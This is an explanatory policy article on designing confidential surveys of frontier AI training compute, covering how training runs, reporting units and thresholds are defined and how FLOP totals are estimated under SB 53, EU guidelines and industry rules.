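# Reporting thresholds and scope rules for confidential surveys of frontier AI training runs

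## Training runs, compute and confidential surveys

A confidential survey of frontier AI training runs is a questionnaire about the computation used to build the most capable AI models. A government office, research institute or industry body sends it to developers, keeps each answer secret, and releases only totals, ranges or general findings. Statistical agencies have long collected data on wages, turnover and energy use from businesses on these terms. Training runs are harder to survey because developers have no agreed definition of a run or rule for which computation counts as part of it.

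The term "frontier" is also imprecise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, applies it both to companies that train the leading models from scratch and to companies that significantly extend what an existing frontier model can do.

### How a frontier model is made

A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training determines their values. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds in an enormous collection of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly statistical report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

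A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* turns it into a product. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Post-training changes the weights, as pre-training does, but much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

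The last stage is *inference*, in which the model answers customers' questions and its weights stay the same. Each answer takes some computation. Alongside these stages, developers do a lot of other work, such as small trial runs, runs that fail and generating artificial training data. *R&D compute* is all the computation a developer uses to create models, including experiments and abandoned runs but excluding serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explains that developers use large fleets of the same sort of chip for research, training and serving. A count of a company's chips therefore does not show how much training it did.

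### What a FLOP total measures

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of operations that a stated counting rule attributes to training a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a computer, which engineers give in operations per second. Speed and total are related in the way that a car's speed relates to the distance it covers. Take a cluster of chips with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second, suppose that it manages 40% of this in practice, and let it run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

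10^20 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Training runs vary widely in total compute. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, was for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024, about 800 times less.

Total training compute measures an input rather than the model's ability. As methods improve, two runs of equal size from different years can produce models of quite different ability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that if developers can reach a fixed test score with half the compute they needed a year earlier, compute efficiency has doubled. Governments still want the total because it bears on cost and energy use, and because regulators use it as a rough early sign of capability before anyone can test the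 finished model.

### The vocabulary of a survey

Before a statistics office can ask how much compute went into large training runs between July and September 2026, it has to settle several things.

The *reporting population* is everything that the survey's rules bring into scope, here every large run that a developer in the country finished in those three months. A *reporting threshold* is the size above which a unit must or should appear in the answers. The population's size may be unknown beforehand. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, it could only estimate that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the rule's thresholds (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024).

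The *reporting unit* is what one answer describes. A developer that finished three runs fills in three forms if the unit is the run, or one form with a total if the unit is the developer.

To survey a population, an office needs a *list of respondents* with names and addresses it can send the form to. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scoring of AI developers' openness, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted a list of 23 companies. Lists go out of date, so a start-up that finished its first big run in August 2026 belongs to the imaginary office's population but is probably missing from its list.

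The *reference period* is July to September. It matters more here than in most industries because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's estimate. A figure without a date is therefore close to useless, and the survey needs a separate rule for runs that fall only partly within the period, such as one that started in May and ended in August.

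*Coverage* is the share of the population that the survey captures, and it can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by number of runs or by compute. If a country has one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a hundred runs of 10^23, a survey that captures only the largest run covers 1% of the runs and 98% of the compute. Counts are most prone to error at low thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that, at around 10^23 FLOP, the total number of published models could easily be four times the number in its projections for "notable" models.

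### Where an answer can go

Suppose a developer has just finished a training run that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. People outside the company can learn that figure in more than one way, and how they learn it affects every later decision the survey's designers make.

The developer can publish the figure in the technical report that accompanies the model. Anyone can then link the figure to the model, compare it with others and dispute it. With this approach, called *public disclosure*, the developer decides whether to publish, what the figure includes and whether to do the same for next year's model.

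A company can instead send a training run's compute to a regulator in a *confidential report about a named model*. An official then knows which company trained which model at what scale, and can ask questions or prepare tests. The public learns nothing unless the official acts. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, sixteen companies promised to share information they could not publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists expected FLOP among the information companies could share under that promise before a run begins.

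A developer can also report its training compute in a *confidential survey*. The collecting body combines the answers and publishes something like "seven developers finished eleven runs above 10^26 FLOP this quarter". Readers learn about the industry but, if the body keeps individual answers confidential, nothing about the company. Nobody outside the collecting body can connect the compute to a particular model, so a researcher studying how compute turns into ability will learn less from these totals than from a single honest technical report.

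None of these channels guarantees that the number is right. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors with access to a company's private records verify the company's claims, and it gives a training compute figure as one example of a claim they might check.

### What the public record is missing

Developers do not publish their figures on a common basis, which is the main reason to collect them confidentially. The most detailed recent count is Costa's (2026) *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from trends in compute and capability, found that the data were inadequate for this, and instead audited the data as they stood on 12 August 2026. The audit covers 62 systems, some closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself) and some open-weight (anyone can download the weights).

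| Systems in Costa's audit | With a compute figure | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| All | 43 | 19 | 62 |

The 19 missing compute figures include those for every closed release from 2026 in the set. Costa took the values mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, whose tables include outsiders' estimates, so a release could count as having a figure even if its developer published none. Where a figure is missing, these standard sources had no usable estimate either.

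Costa's selection of systems limits what the table can show. Costa included some because they had the records that the planned forecast needed, and others because they were important and had public release data. Costa calls the result an audit sample, not a census, and names four known systems that it leaves out. The forecast needed training compute and a "time horizon" from the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Costa's totals imply that every one of the 62 systems has at least one of the two, and no open-weight system has a time horizon. An open-weight system with no compute figure may therefore have been left out of the set. So having compute figures for all 35 open-weight systems is weak evidence about open-weight models in general, although outsiders can estimate their compute more easily because they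 have the weights.

All 19 closed systems without a compute figure have a METR horizon, so the public can look up roughly what these systems can do but not how much compute went into training them. Only seven systems in the whole audit have both numbers, which is far too few to say much about how one depends on the other. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, since disclosure varies with the developer, the date and whether the weights are open.

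The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI reports a similar pattern across a larger set of models. Developers no longer disclose parameter counts (the number of weights), dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code. American developers have also not directly reported training compute in recent years, so the Index cannot fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, but the Index attributes this apparent plateau at least partly to missing data, because the frontier laboratories stopped reporting.

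Outside estimates supply some of the missing figures. Epoch AI estimates training compute from a developer's hardware and how long it ran, or by counting the operations needed to train a model of known design on a known amount of data. When neither is possible, it can infer compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is public. But the first two methods depend on details that developers have stopped publishing, and the third is circular when used to study how compute affects test scores.

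Average scores on the transparency index that Wan and colleagues run rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not fully comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed their indicators for 2025. That change does not affect comparisons of individual disclosures, and AI21 Labs gave its FLOP figure in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, lists compute among the major gaps that remain.

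The rise in 2024 is at least as interesting for a survey designer, because it seems to show that asking companies for information sometimes works. The index team began asking companies to submit reports that year, and several disclosed the FLOP used to train their flagship models for the first time. The team asked again in 2025, but had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies it scored.

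Companies most likely withhold training compute figures for the reason Belfield gives. Compute is a large part of a model's cost, so a published figure helps competitors estimate a company's spending and how capable its next model may be. A survey that keeps individual answers confidential removes most of that objection, but it doesn't reduce the staff time needed to respond or address a company's reluctance to share such numbers with officials at all.

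### Whether anyone has run such a survey

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any organization has asked frontier developers to report their training compute on a common form, kept the answers confidential and published statistics from them. A purely private survey could have gone unnoticed, but it would have produced no public figures.

The most similar survey was a mandatory one in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent it on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful general-purpose models, according to the Federal Register. The bureau later described a survey from that year as a pilot for its proposed reporting rule. No statistics from the answers seem to have been published.

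Other efforts share some of these features. The questionnaire behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) goes to AI companies, but it covers safety practices and the institute publishes the answers. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has published outside estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

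A survey of researchers comes closer in method, though its respondents were mostly academics. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) compared the number of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, that first authors reported using with the number given in their papers. Both numbers were available for 140 papers. In 65 cases (46.4%) the author reported more GPUs than the paper listed, and in 21 (15.0%) fewer. Respondents' comments suggest that the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the final paper. If so, people with no obvious wish to hide anything gave two different numbers because the questionnaire and the paper covered different work.

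The March 2026 proposal by Chan and colleagues is the closest thing to a blueprint. They recommend that governments build systems for AI companies to report confidentially, possibly producing industry-wide aggregates, and name the distribution of compute across R&D activities as a promising candidate for reporting. They say systems that can classify compute use must first be developed.

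## What counts as one training run and who reports it

Suppose a developer trains a large model in the spring, trains it further in the summer on newer text, and sells four products built on the result. The developer could reasonably report one, four, or six items on the questionnaire, and the right number depends on the reporting unit.

### Four possible units

A *run* starts with a set of weights, either random or inherited from an earlier model, and changes them until the developer stops training. A survey of runs can show how large the biggest runs are and how fast they are growing.

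A *base model* is the set of weights at the end of pre-training. Counting base models shows how many separately pre-trained models the industry's products are built on.

A *model family* is a base model trained from scratch plus every model whose weights derive from it. The family total measures how much compute a company has put into one line of products, including work done after the base model was trained.

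The *developer* is the simplest unit. One answer per company shows how many companies train at a given scale and how concentrated that training is, but it doesn't provide information about individual models. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for assessing whole organisations for safety, because an assessor who examines one component in isolation can draw the wrong conclusion about the company's overall risk.

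Individual products make a poor unit because two of them may differ only by a little fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. For this reason, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or model families, though it leaves the practical details to others.

### Where a run starts and stops

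Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If a chip fails, engineers reload the last checkpoint and carry on, and nobody would call that a new run. But a developer can also reload a checkpoint a year later and train it on fresh data, which is called *continued pre-training* and is technically much the same operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, warns that the idea of a discrete training run is becoming more ambiguous as developers move to continuous and multi-stage training.

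Ambiguity about what counts as one training run matters most near a reporting threshold. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and continues training it a year later with another 4 × 10^25. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and each run is counted separately, the developer reports neither, even though the resulting model has had 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training. A developer could also split a run on purpose to stay out of the survey.

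California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), closes this gap. It defines a model's compute to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The continued model in the example therefore counts as 1.2 × 10^26.

This works for a law that applies a threshold to each model separately, but a survey that publishes sums can count the same compute twice. Suppose the developer makes a second continued run of 5 × 10^25 operations from the same base. The two continued models have totals of 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26, which add up to 2.5 × 10^26. The developer's chips performed only 1.7 × 10^26 operations, and the sum is higher because it includes the base run twice.

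The European Union avoids the problem by defining a model very broadly. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities and includes everything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release. Both continued runs would fall under one model. An earlier draft also covered modifications by the original company, according to *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a guide to the EU's AI Act, but the final guidelines apply their test for new models only to modifications by others. A company could therefore keep training an old base for years, use more compute than in the original run, and still have one model. A survey that copied this rule would miss that growth unless it also asked how much new compute was used in each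 period.

Two data centres that jointly update one set of weights are doing one run, which should be reported once. If each site reports separately, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 becomes two of 8 × 10^25, and both fall below the threshold. Independent runs whose results the developer later combines are harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, recommends treating separately trained models as one model and counting all their compute if the developer joins them and trains the result further. A chatbot and a safety filter that only work side by side still count as two models. The European Commission also counts the compute behind merged weights. Such totals can overstate what a model can do, because merging two models adds up their compute without a proportional gain in capability, as Erben and colleagues point out.

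Suppose a training run uses 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate from May to August, half in the second quarter and half in the third. If the survey assigns runs to the quarter in which they finish, all of the compute counts toward the third. If it divides the compute by when it was used, each quarter gets 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run falls below a quarterly threshold of 2 × 10^26 and goes unreported. Assigning runs by completion date is better for a survey of runs, provided that the form also covers unfinished runs.

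A survey of completed runs will miss a run that a developer abandons partway, such as one planned at 3 × 10^26 FLOP but stopped at 1.4 × 10^26 because of poor results. By contrast, SB 53 covers a developer that has only begun to train a frontier model, if it intends to use enough compute. The EU AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold, which can be before training ends. Both laws could therefore apply to a company that never finishes its model.

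Erben and colleagues recommend notifications at three points: when the company has settled its compute allocation, usually three to four weeks before training starts; after training; and when the model is final. A quarterly survey could get most of the benefit by adding one question on whether each run is under way, finished, paused or abandoned. It should ask for the compute used so far, because the planned compute may never be used. If the developer later resumes training from the abandoned checkpoint, its report on the new run should identify that checkpoint so that nobody counts the first 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP twice.

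### Variants, small copies and models that stay inside

The Frontier Model Forum proposes that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a compute threshold, the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. Developers could judge "best" by public or private tests, their own overall evaluation, or other specified criteria. The Forum argues that assessing and reporting on every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information.

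That argument is much stronger for safety assessments than for a compute survey. Testing another variant for dangerous abilities can take weeks, while looking up another compute figure takes far less work. The best variant also may not be the one with the most training, and companies may choose it differently. A compute survey that covers only one variant per base model would do better to ask for the one trained with the most compute.

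How much training the Forum's rule leaves out depends on how much follows the base model. Erben and colleagues estimate from published details that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they cite an estimate that post-training as a whole took roughly 20% of the compute budget. If four variants each have that much separate post-training, leaving out three of them omits a considerable amount of compute.

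In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, its teacher, so that the small model gains much of the teacher's ability without inheriting its weights. New York's original frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, covered such models if their own compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state dropped that clause when it amended the law in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The European Commission does not count the teacher's training toward the small model's compute total. It is less clear whether a company's own distilled model is a separate model, because the Commission's guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw.

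For a survey, the cleanest rule is to classify a model by where its starting weights came from. Under this rule, a distilled model that starts from random weights is a new base model. If it is large enough, the developer reports it and notes which model was its teacher.

A survey that covers only released models could miss one of the largest training runs in the world. For example, a company could train a teacher model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house and sell a small model distilled from it that took 10^24 FLOP to train.

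Existing rules only partly cover internal models. The European Commission regards a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A teacher model might meet this test, but a model that only helps researchers with experiments probably would not. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they make a model available to others. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Neither rule produces a count of internal runs. A confidential survey can easily get one by covering models when they are trained rather than when they are released.

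### When another company changes the model

Other developers can train an open-weight model further. Counting every resulting model as new and reportable could leave a survey with thousands of respondents, but exempting them all would let a company build a frontier model on someone else's base and stay out of the survey.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is an indicative criterion for whether the change is significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and describes such cases as exceptional. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

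The test depends on the original model's training compute, which developers often keep secret. A modifier that can neither learn nor estimate this figure uses a fallback threshold. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of that is about 1.7 × 10^26, fifty times the fallback. A modifier that adds 10^25 FLOP to this model therefore becomes a provider if the original developer has kept the figure secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, but not if the figure is public.

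California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed amount instead. A fine-tune of a covered model would also have been a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The two tests nearly agree for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 5 × 10^26, the fixed amount is only 6% of the original compute. A fixed amount is easier to apply because the modifier needs to know only its own compute, but it covers relatively smaller changes as base models grow.

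SB 53 has no separate test for companies that modify another developer's model, and readers disagree about whether it covers them. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, took the law to cover only companies that themselves used the required compute, which would exempt a company that customises another's model. A reader objected in the comments that the definition expressly includes the original training run. An article in Lawfare also finds that the statute seems to count the base model's pre-training, and adds that fine-tuners may struggle to find out how much compute that took. If that reading is right, a start-up that spends 10^22 FLOP fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has made a frontier model. Five hundred such start-ups would add 500 frontier models and, in a survey that summed the totals, 10^29 FLOP of repeatedly counted pre-training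 compute.

### One family tree, counted six ways

Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company trains a base model from scratch with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It makes two continued runs from that base, one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and one of 6 × 10^25. It post-trains each continued model into two products, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP per product. It also starts another branch from the base and abandons it after 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The eight runs use 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The company releases all four products within six months.

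| Reporting unit | Units of any size | Units above 10^26 | Sum of compute reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, own compute only | 8 | 1 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Base model, with inherited compute | 3 | 3 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| Product, with inherited compute as in SB 53 | 4 | 4 | 8.0 × 10^26 |
| Best product in six months (Frontier Model Forum) | 1 | 1 | up to 2.15 × 10^26 |
| Model family | 1 | 1 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
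| Developer | 1 | 1 | 3.0 × 10^26 |

In the second row, each finished continued run counts as a new base model. The Forum's brief does not specify whether such runs would also count as new base models under its rule. If they would, the rule would result in two reports. The family total falls to 2.6 × 10^26 if the survey leaves out the abandoned branch.

So an honest company could report anything from 1.5 × 10^26 to 8.0 × 10^26 for the same work. Counting by product gives a total that is far too high because it includes the base run four times. Counting single runs gives a total that is too low because only the base run is above the threshold, and the seven smaller runs used half of the company's compute.

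Ownership also changes the count. If another company had made the larger continued run, its 6 × 10^25 FLOP would be 40% of the original compute, which is enough to make that company a provider in the EU. The smaller continued run, at 20%, would not be enough.

It is probably best to use inherited compute to decide what is in scope and each run's own compute for the survey's totals. A family of models enters the survey once any model in it passes the threshold, counting the compute of the runs it descends from. The developer then lists the family's runs, each with its own compute, its status and a code for the run it started from. If the developer also notes which runs became products, the collecting body can work out almost every figure in the table without counting an operation twice. It would still need the developer to judge which product is best.

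Reporting this way takes developers more work than reporting a single total. It also gives the collecting body details of how each company builds its models, which would be valuable to competitors. A floor for small runs would reduce the work. Erben and colleagues propose that companies need not track components in detail if those components together use less than 20% of training compute. In the example, the four post-training runs come to about 7%, so the company could report them on one line.

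### Who fills in the form

Large AI laboratories often belong to bigger groups, and a questionnaire sent to both the laboratory and its parent may get two answers or none. SB 53 defines a company's affiliates as anyone that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, but uses the definition only for the law's revenue test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on the law's implementation, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faced in November 2026. A survey can borrow the definition of control and have the parent file one return covering all the laboratories it controls, listed by name so that the collecting body can remove duplicates.

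Joint projects need a named respondent. When one company commissions a model from another and markets it, the European Commission treats the first company as the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission decides case by case. These rules depend on someone putting the model on the market, so they don't identify a respondent for internal models or abandoned runs. Control of the weights is a better test for a survey, and the Commission considers it an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. The company with control may have to get the compute figure from the partner that ran the training, so their contract should provide for that.

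Under the same test, a developer that trains on a cloud company's chips reports the run, and the cloud company does not, even though it owns the hardware. If both reported, every rented run would count twice. Cloud companies could still help check developers' reports. Erben and colleagues note that these companies hold data about their customers' workloads that could be used to estimate a run's size, though access to it might require new legislation or voluntary cooperation.

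Foreign subsidiaries cause the most trouble when several countries run surveys. For example, an American group's British laboratory might train a model in a Norwegian data centre. If the United States counts runs by parent company, Britain by laboratory and Norway by the location of the chips, the run appears three times in the combined total. If instead the United States and Britain count only chips on their own soil and Norway counts only Norwegian companies, no country counts it. The EU's obligations depend on where a company offers the model, so they can also apply to this run, regardless of the other three countries' rules. A national survey should therefore choose one basis, preferably the country of the parent company, and ask for the laboratory's country and the location of the chips as separate items. Statisticians in other countries could then match their totals without asking the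 developer again.

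## Which computation is counted

A developer that knows which training run to report still has to estimate how much computation it used, because no meter in the data centre shows the total. Engineers can base the estimate on the model's design or on the chips that trained it. They also have to decide how much of the surrounding work to include, and companies that agree on the arithmetic can still disagree widely about that.

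In a hypothetical project, a company pre-trains a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (weights) on every token. The model has 400 billion parameters. The company trains it on 25 trillion tokens and then applies reinforcement learning. Some of the training text was generated by an older, slightly larger model that the company also built.

### Counting from the model

For a dense model, engineers use a simple approximation:

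C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. In the backward pass the software works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much. For the invented project, pre-training comes to:

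6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This method takes less work because the developer knows both inputs before training starts. It leaves out some minor operations, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts such shortcuts if together they change the total by less than 5%.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U its utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips reach in practice. Suppose the company pre-trained its model on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 88 days (7.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The European Commission, in its 2025 guidelines, takes the peak speed of this chip as 989 trillion operations per second, which gives:

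20,000 × 7.6 million × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is the least certain input when compute is estimated from chip time. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of a language model published only its chip time, 370,000 hours. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35%, the estimate would have been about 4.6 × 10^23. A developer can measure its own utilisation, so its estimate should be better than an outsider's if the form asks for that measurement.

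The Frontier Model Forum describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak operations, with no utilisation term. Taken literally, this formula would give 1.5 × 10^26 operations for the invented pre-training run, which is 2.5 times the correct figure. The Forum suggests the method mainly for a first look at which models might be in scope, where an overestimate does little harm, but an overestimate of this size would be a serious error on a survey form.

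### Where the two methods diverge

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one from each method, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that companies report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. For example, estimates of 6 × 10^25 and 8.4 × 10^25 would give 7.1 × 10^25.

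Averaging makes sense when two estimates are noisy measurements of the same thing. These two estimates often measure different things because, as Erben and colleagues note, a hardware count usually includes all the computation the chips performed. A survey would do better to collect both figures and keep them separate, since the gap between them can help check a declared total.

Recomputation is one cause of the gap. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers discard some and calculate them again when needed. Recalculating all of them takes an extra forward pass, which raises the count from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. The invented company recalculates only some, which adds 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model formula excludes this work. The hardware formula includes it if the engineers counted every operation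 the chips performed when they measured utilisation. They would then have found 43% instead of 40%, and the formula would give a total of 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The errors are much larger for *sparse* models. A sparse model, usually a mixture of experts, sends each token through only some of its parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on any one token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the 50 billion active parameters, but 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if it counts the full trillion, which is twenty times as much and far more than the chips performed.

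The European Commission's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), defined P as the number of parameters active in each forward pass. The final guidelines define P as the total number of parameters but offer the formula only for "some dense" models. For any other model, a company has to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. The final wording is correct, but a busy respondent could easily miss the word "dense", so a survey form should ask for active parameters.

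The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission considers this work negligible for "large" models, which it defines as those with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This appears to be a slip, because the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites compares a twelfth of the input length with the model's *width*, the number of values the model uses to represent one token. Any modern language model meets the Commission's definition. For a model with a width of 16,000, which is about right for 400 billion parameters, the missing work adds roughly 4% when texts are 8,000 tokens long and about two-thirds when they are 128,000. Developers do most pre-training on shorter texts, so the error there is usually small, but it can be large in reinforcement learning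 on long chains of reasoning.

Number precision matters mostly for the hardware method. Chips can calculate with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less exactly, in 8, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles at 8 bits. If the invented company had used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the same chips would have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the 88 days. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Forum reasons that capability depends mainly on the number of operations, though it acknowledges that the workload differs.

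Equal counting works only if the developer enters the right peak speed. In its draft, the European Commission told companies to average the peak speeds of the number formats they used. The final text mentions averaging only for different types of hardware, so it gives no explicit instruction for a run that mixed 8-bit and 16-bit work.

Reinforcement learning stretches both formulas. Writing the model's attempts takes forward passes only, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, while training on them takes the usual 6. Suppose that the invented model writes 17.5 trillion tokens of attempts and that the company trains on 2.5 trillion of them:

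- Writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.75 × 10^13) = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- Training: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The stage takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a company that applied 6 × P × D to the tokens it trained on would report less than a third of that. The hardware method can instead overstate the computation. Chips tend to run well below their usual utilisation when generating text, because they spend much of the time waiting for memory. If the company applies its pre-training utilisation of 40% to chips that ran at 10%, it overstates the computation used to generate text fourfold.

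Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, and training on that move took about 10^11, so more than 99% of the compute went into producing the examples. They count all of it because the games depended on the program's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another model. The same reasoning applies to a language model's attempts at its training tasks, so a survey should ask for the compute used to generate them, including attempts the developer discarded.

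### Three rulebooks

Three published sets of rules cover which work counts as well as the arithmetic. The Forum's brief consists almost entirely of measurement rules, apart from its best-variant rule. The European Commission's guidelines interpret a law that is now in force. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, proposes seven principles for anyone writing such rules.

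| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, final text | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | No rule | Counts, including rejected samples | Counts |
| Open resources | No rule | Public synthetic data exempt; the training behind reused weights counts | Exempt, with a six-month exception for the developer's own releases |
| Training a teacher model | No rule | Exempt | Counts |
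| Discarded branches | Exempt | Not named; exempt if they only taught people lessons | Objects to exempting them |
| Recomputation | Exempt | Exempt | Objects to exempting it |
| Safety-only work | No rule | Tests exempt; training counts | Exempt |
| Permitted estimates | Shortcuts worth less than 5% in total | Any method, within 30% | Reasonable estimates, itemised |

The Commission's entries apply when a company assesses whether its model poses systemic risk under the AI Act, which presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. A survey that copied both definitions would have a break in its figures at 10^25 FLOP, because it would count compute used to generate synthetic data only above that threshold.

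### Synthetic data and open resources

Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. In the invented project, the older model has 500 billion parameters and generated 15 trillion tokens. This took 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company kept 5 trillion of these tokens for training.

The European Commission counts the full 1.5 × 10^25 if the data is not public. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. The AI Act names synthetic data generation as part of training compute, so the Commission had little room to leave it out. Leaving it out would also let a company lower its reported total while improving its model, by shifting compute from training to generating and filtering better data.

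The main argument against counting the compute used to generate training data is the burden on companies. They often generate data before they know which model will use it, several models may share one dataset, and much of the data may never reach a final training mix. If another company's model generated the data, the developer may not know how much compute each answer took or how many answers the supplier rejected. In its draft, the European Commission acknowledged this problem and allowed documented estimates.

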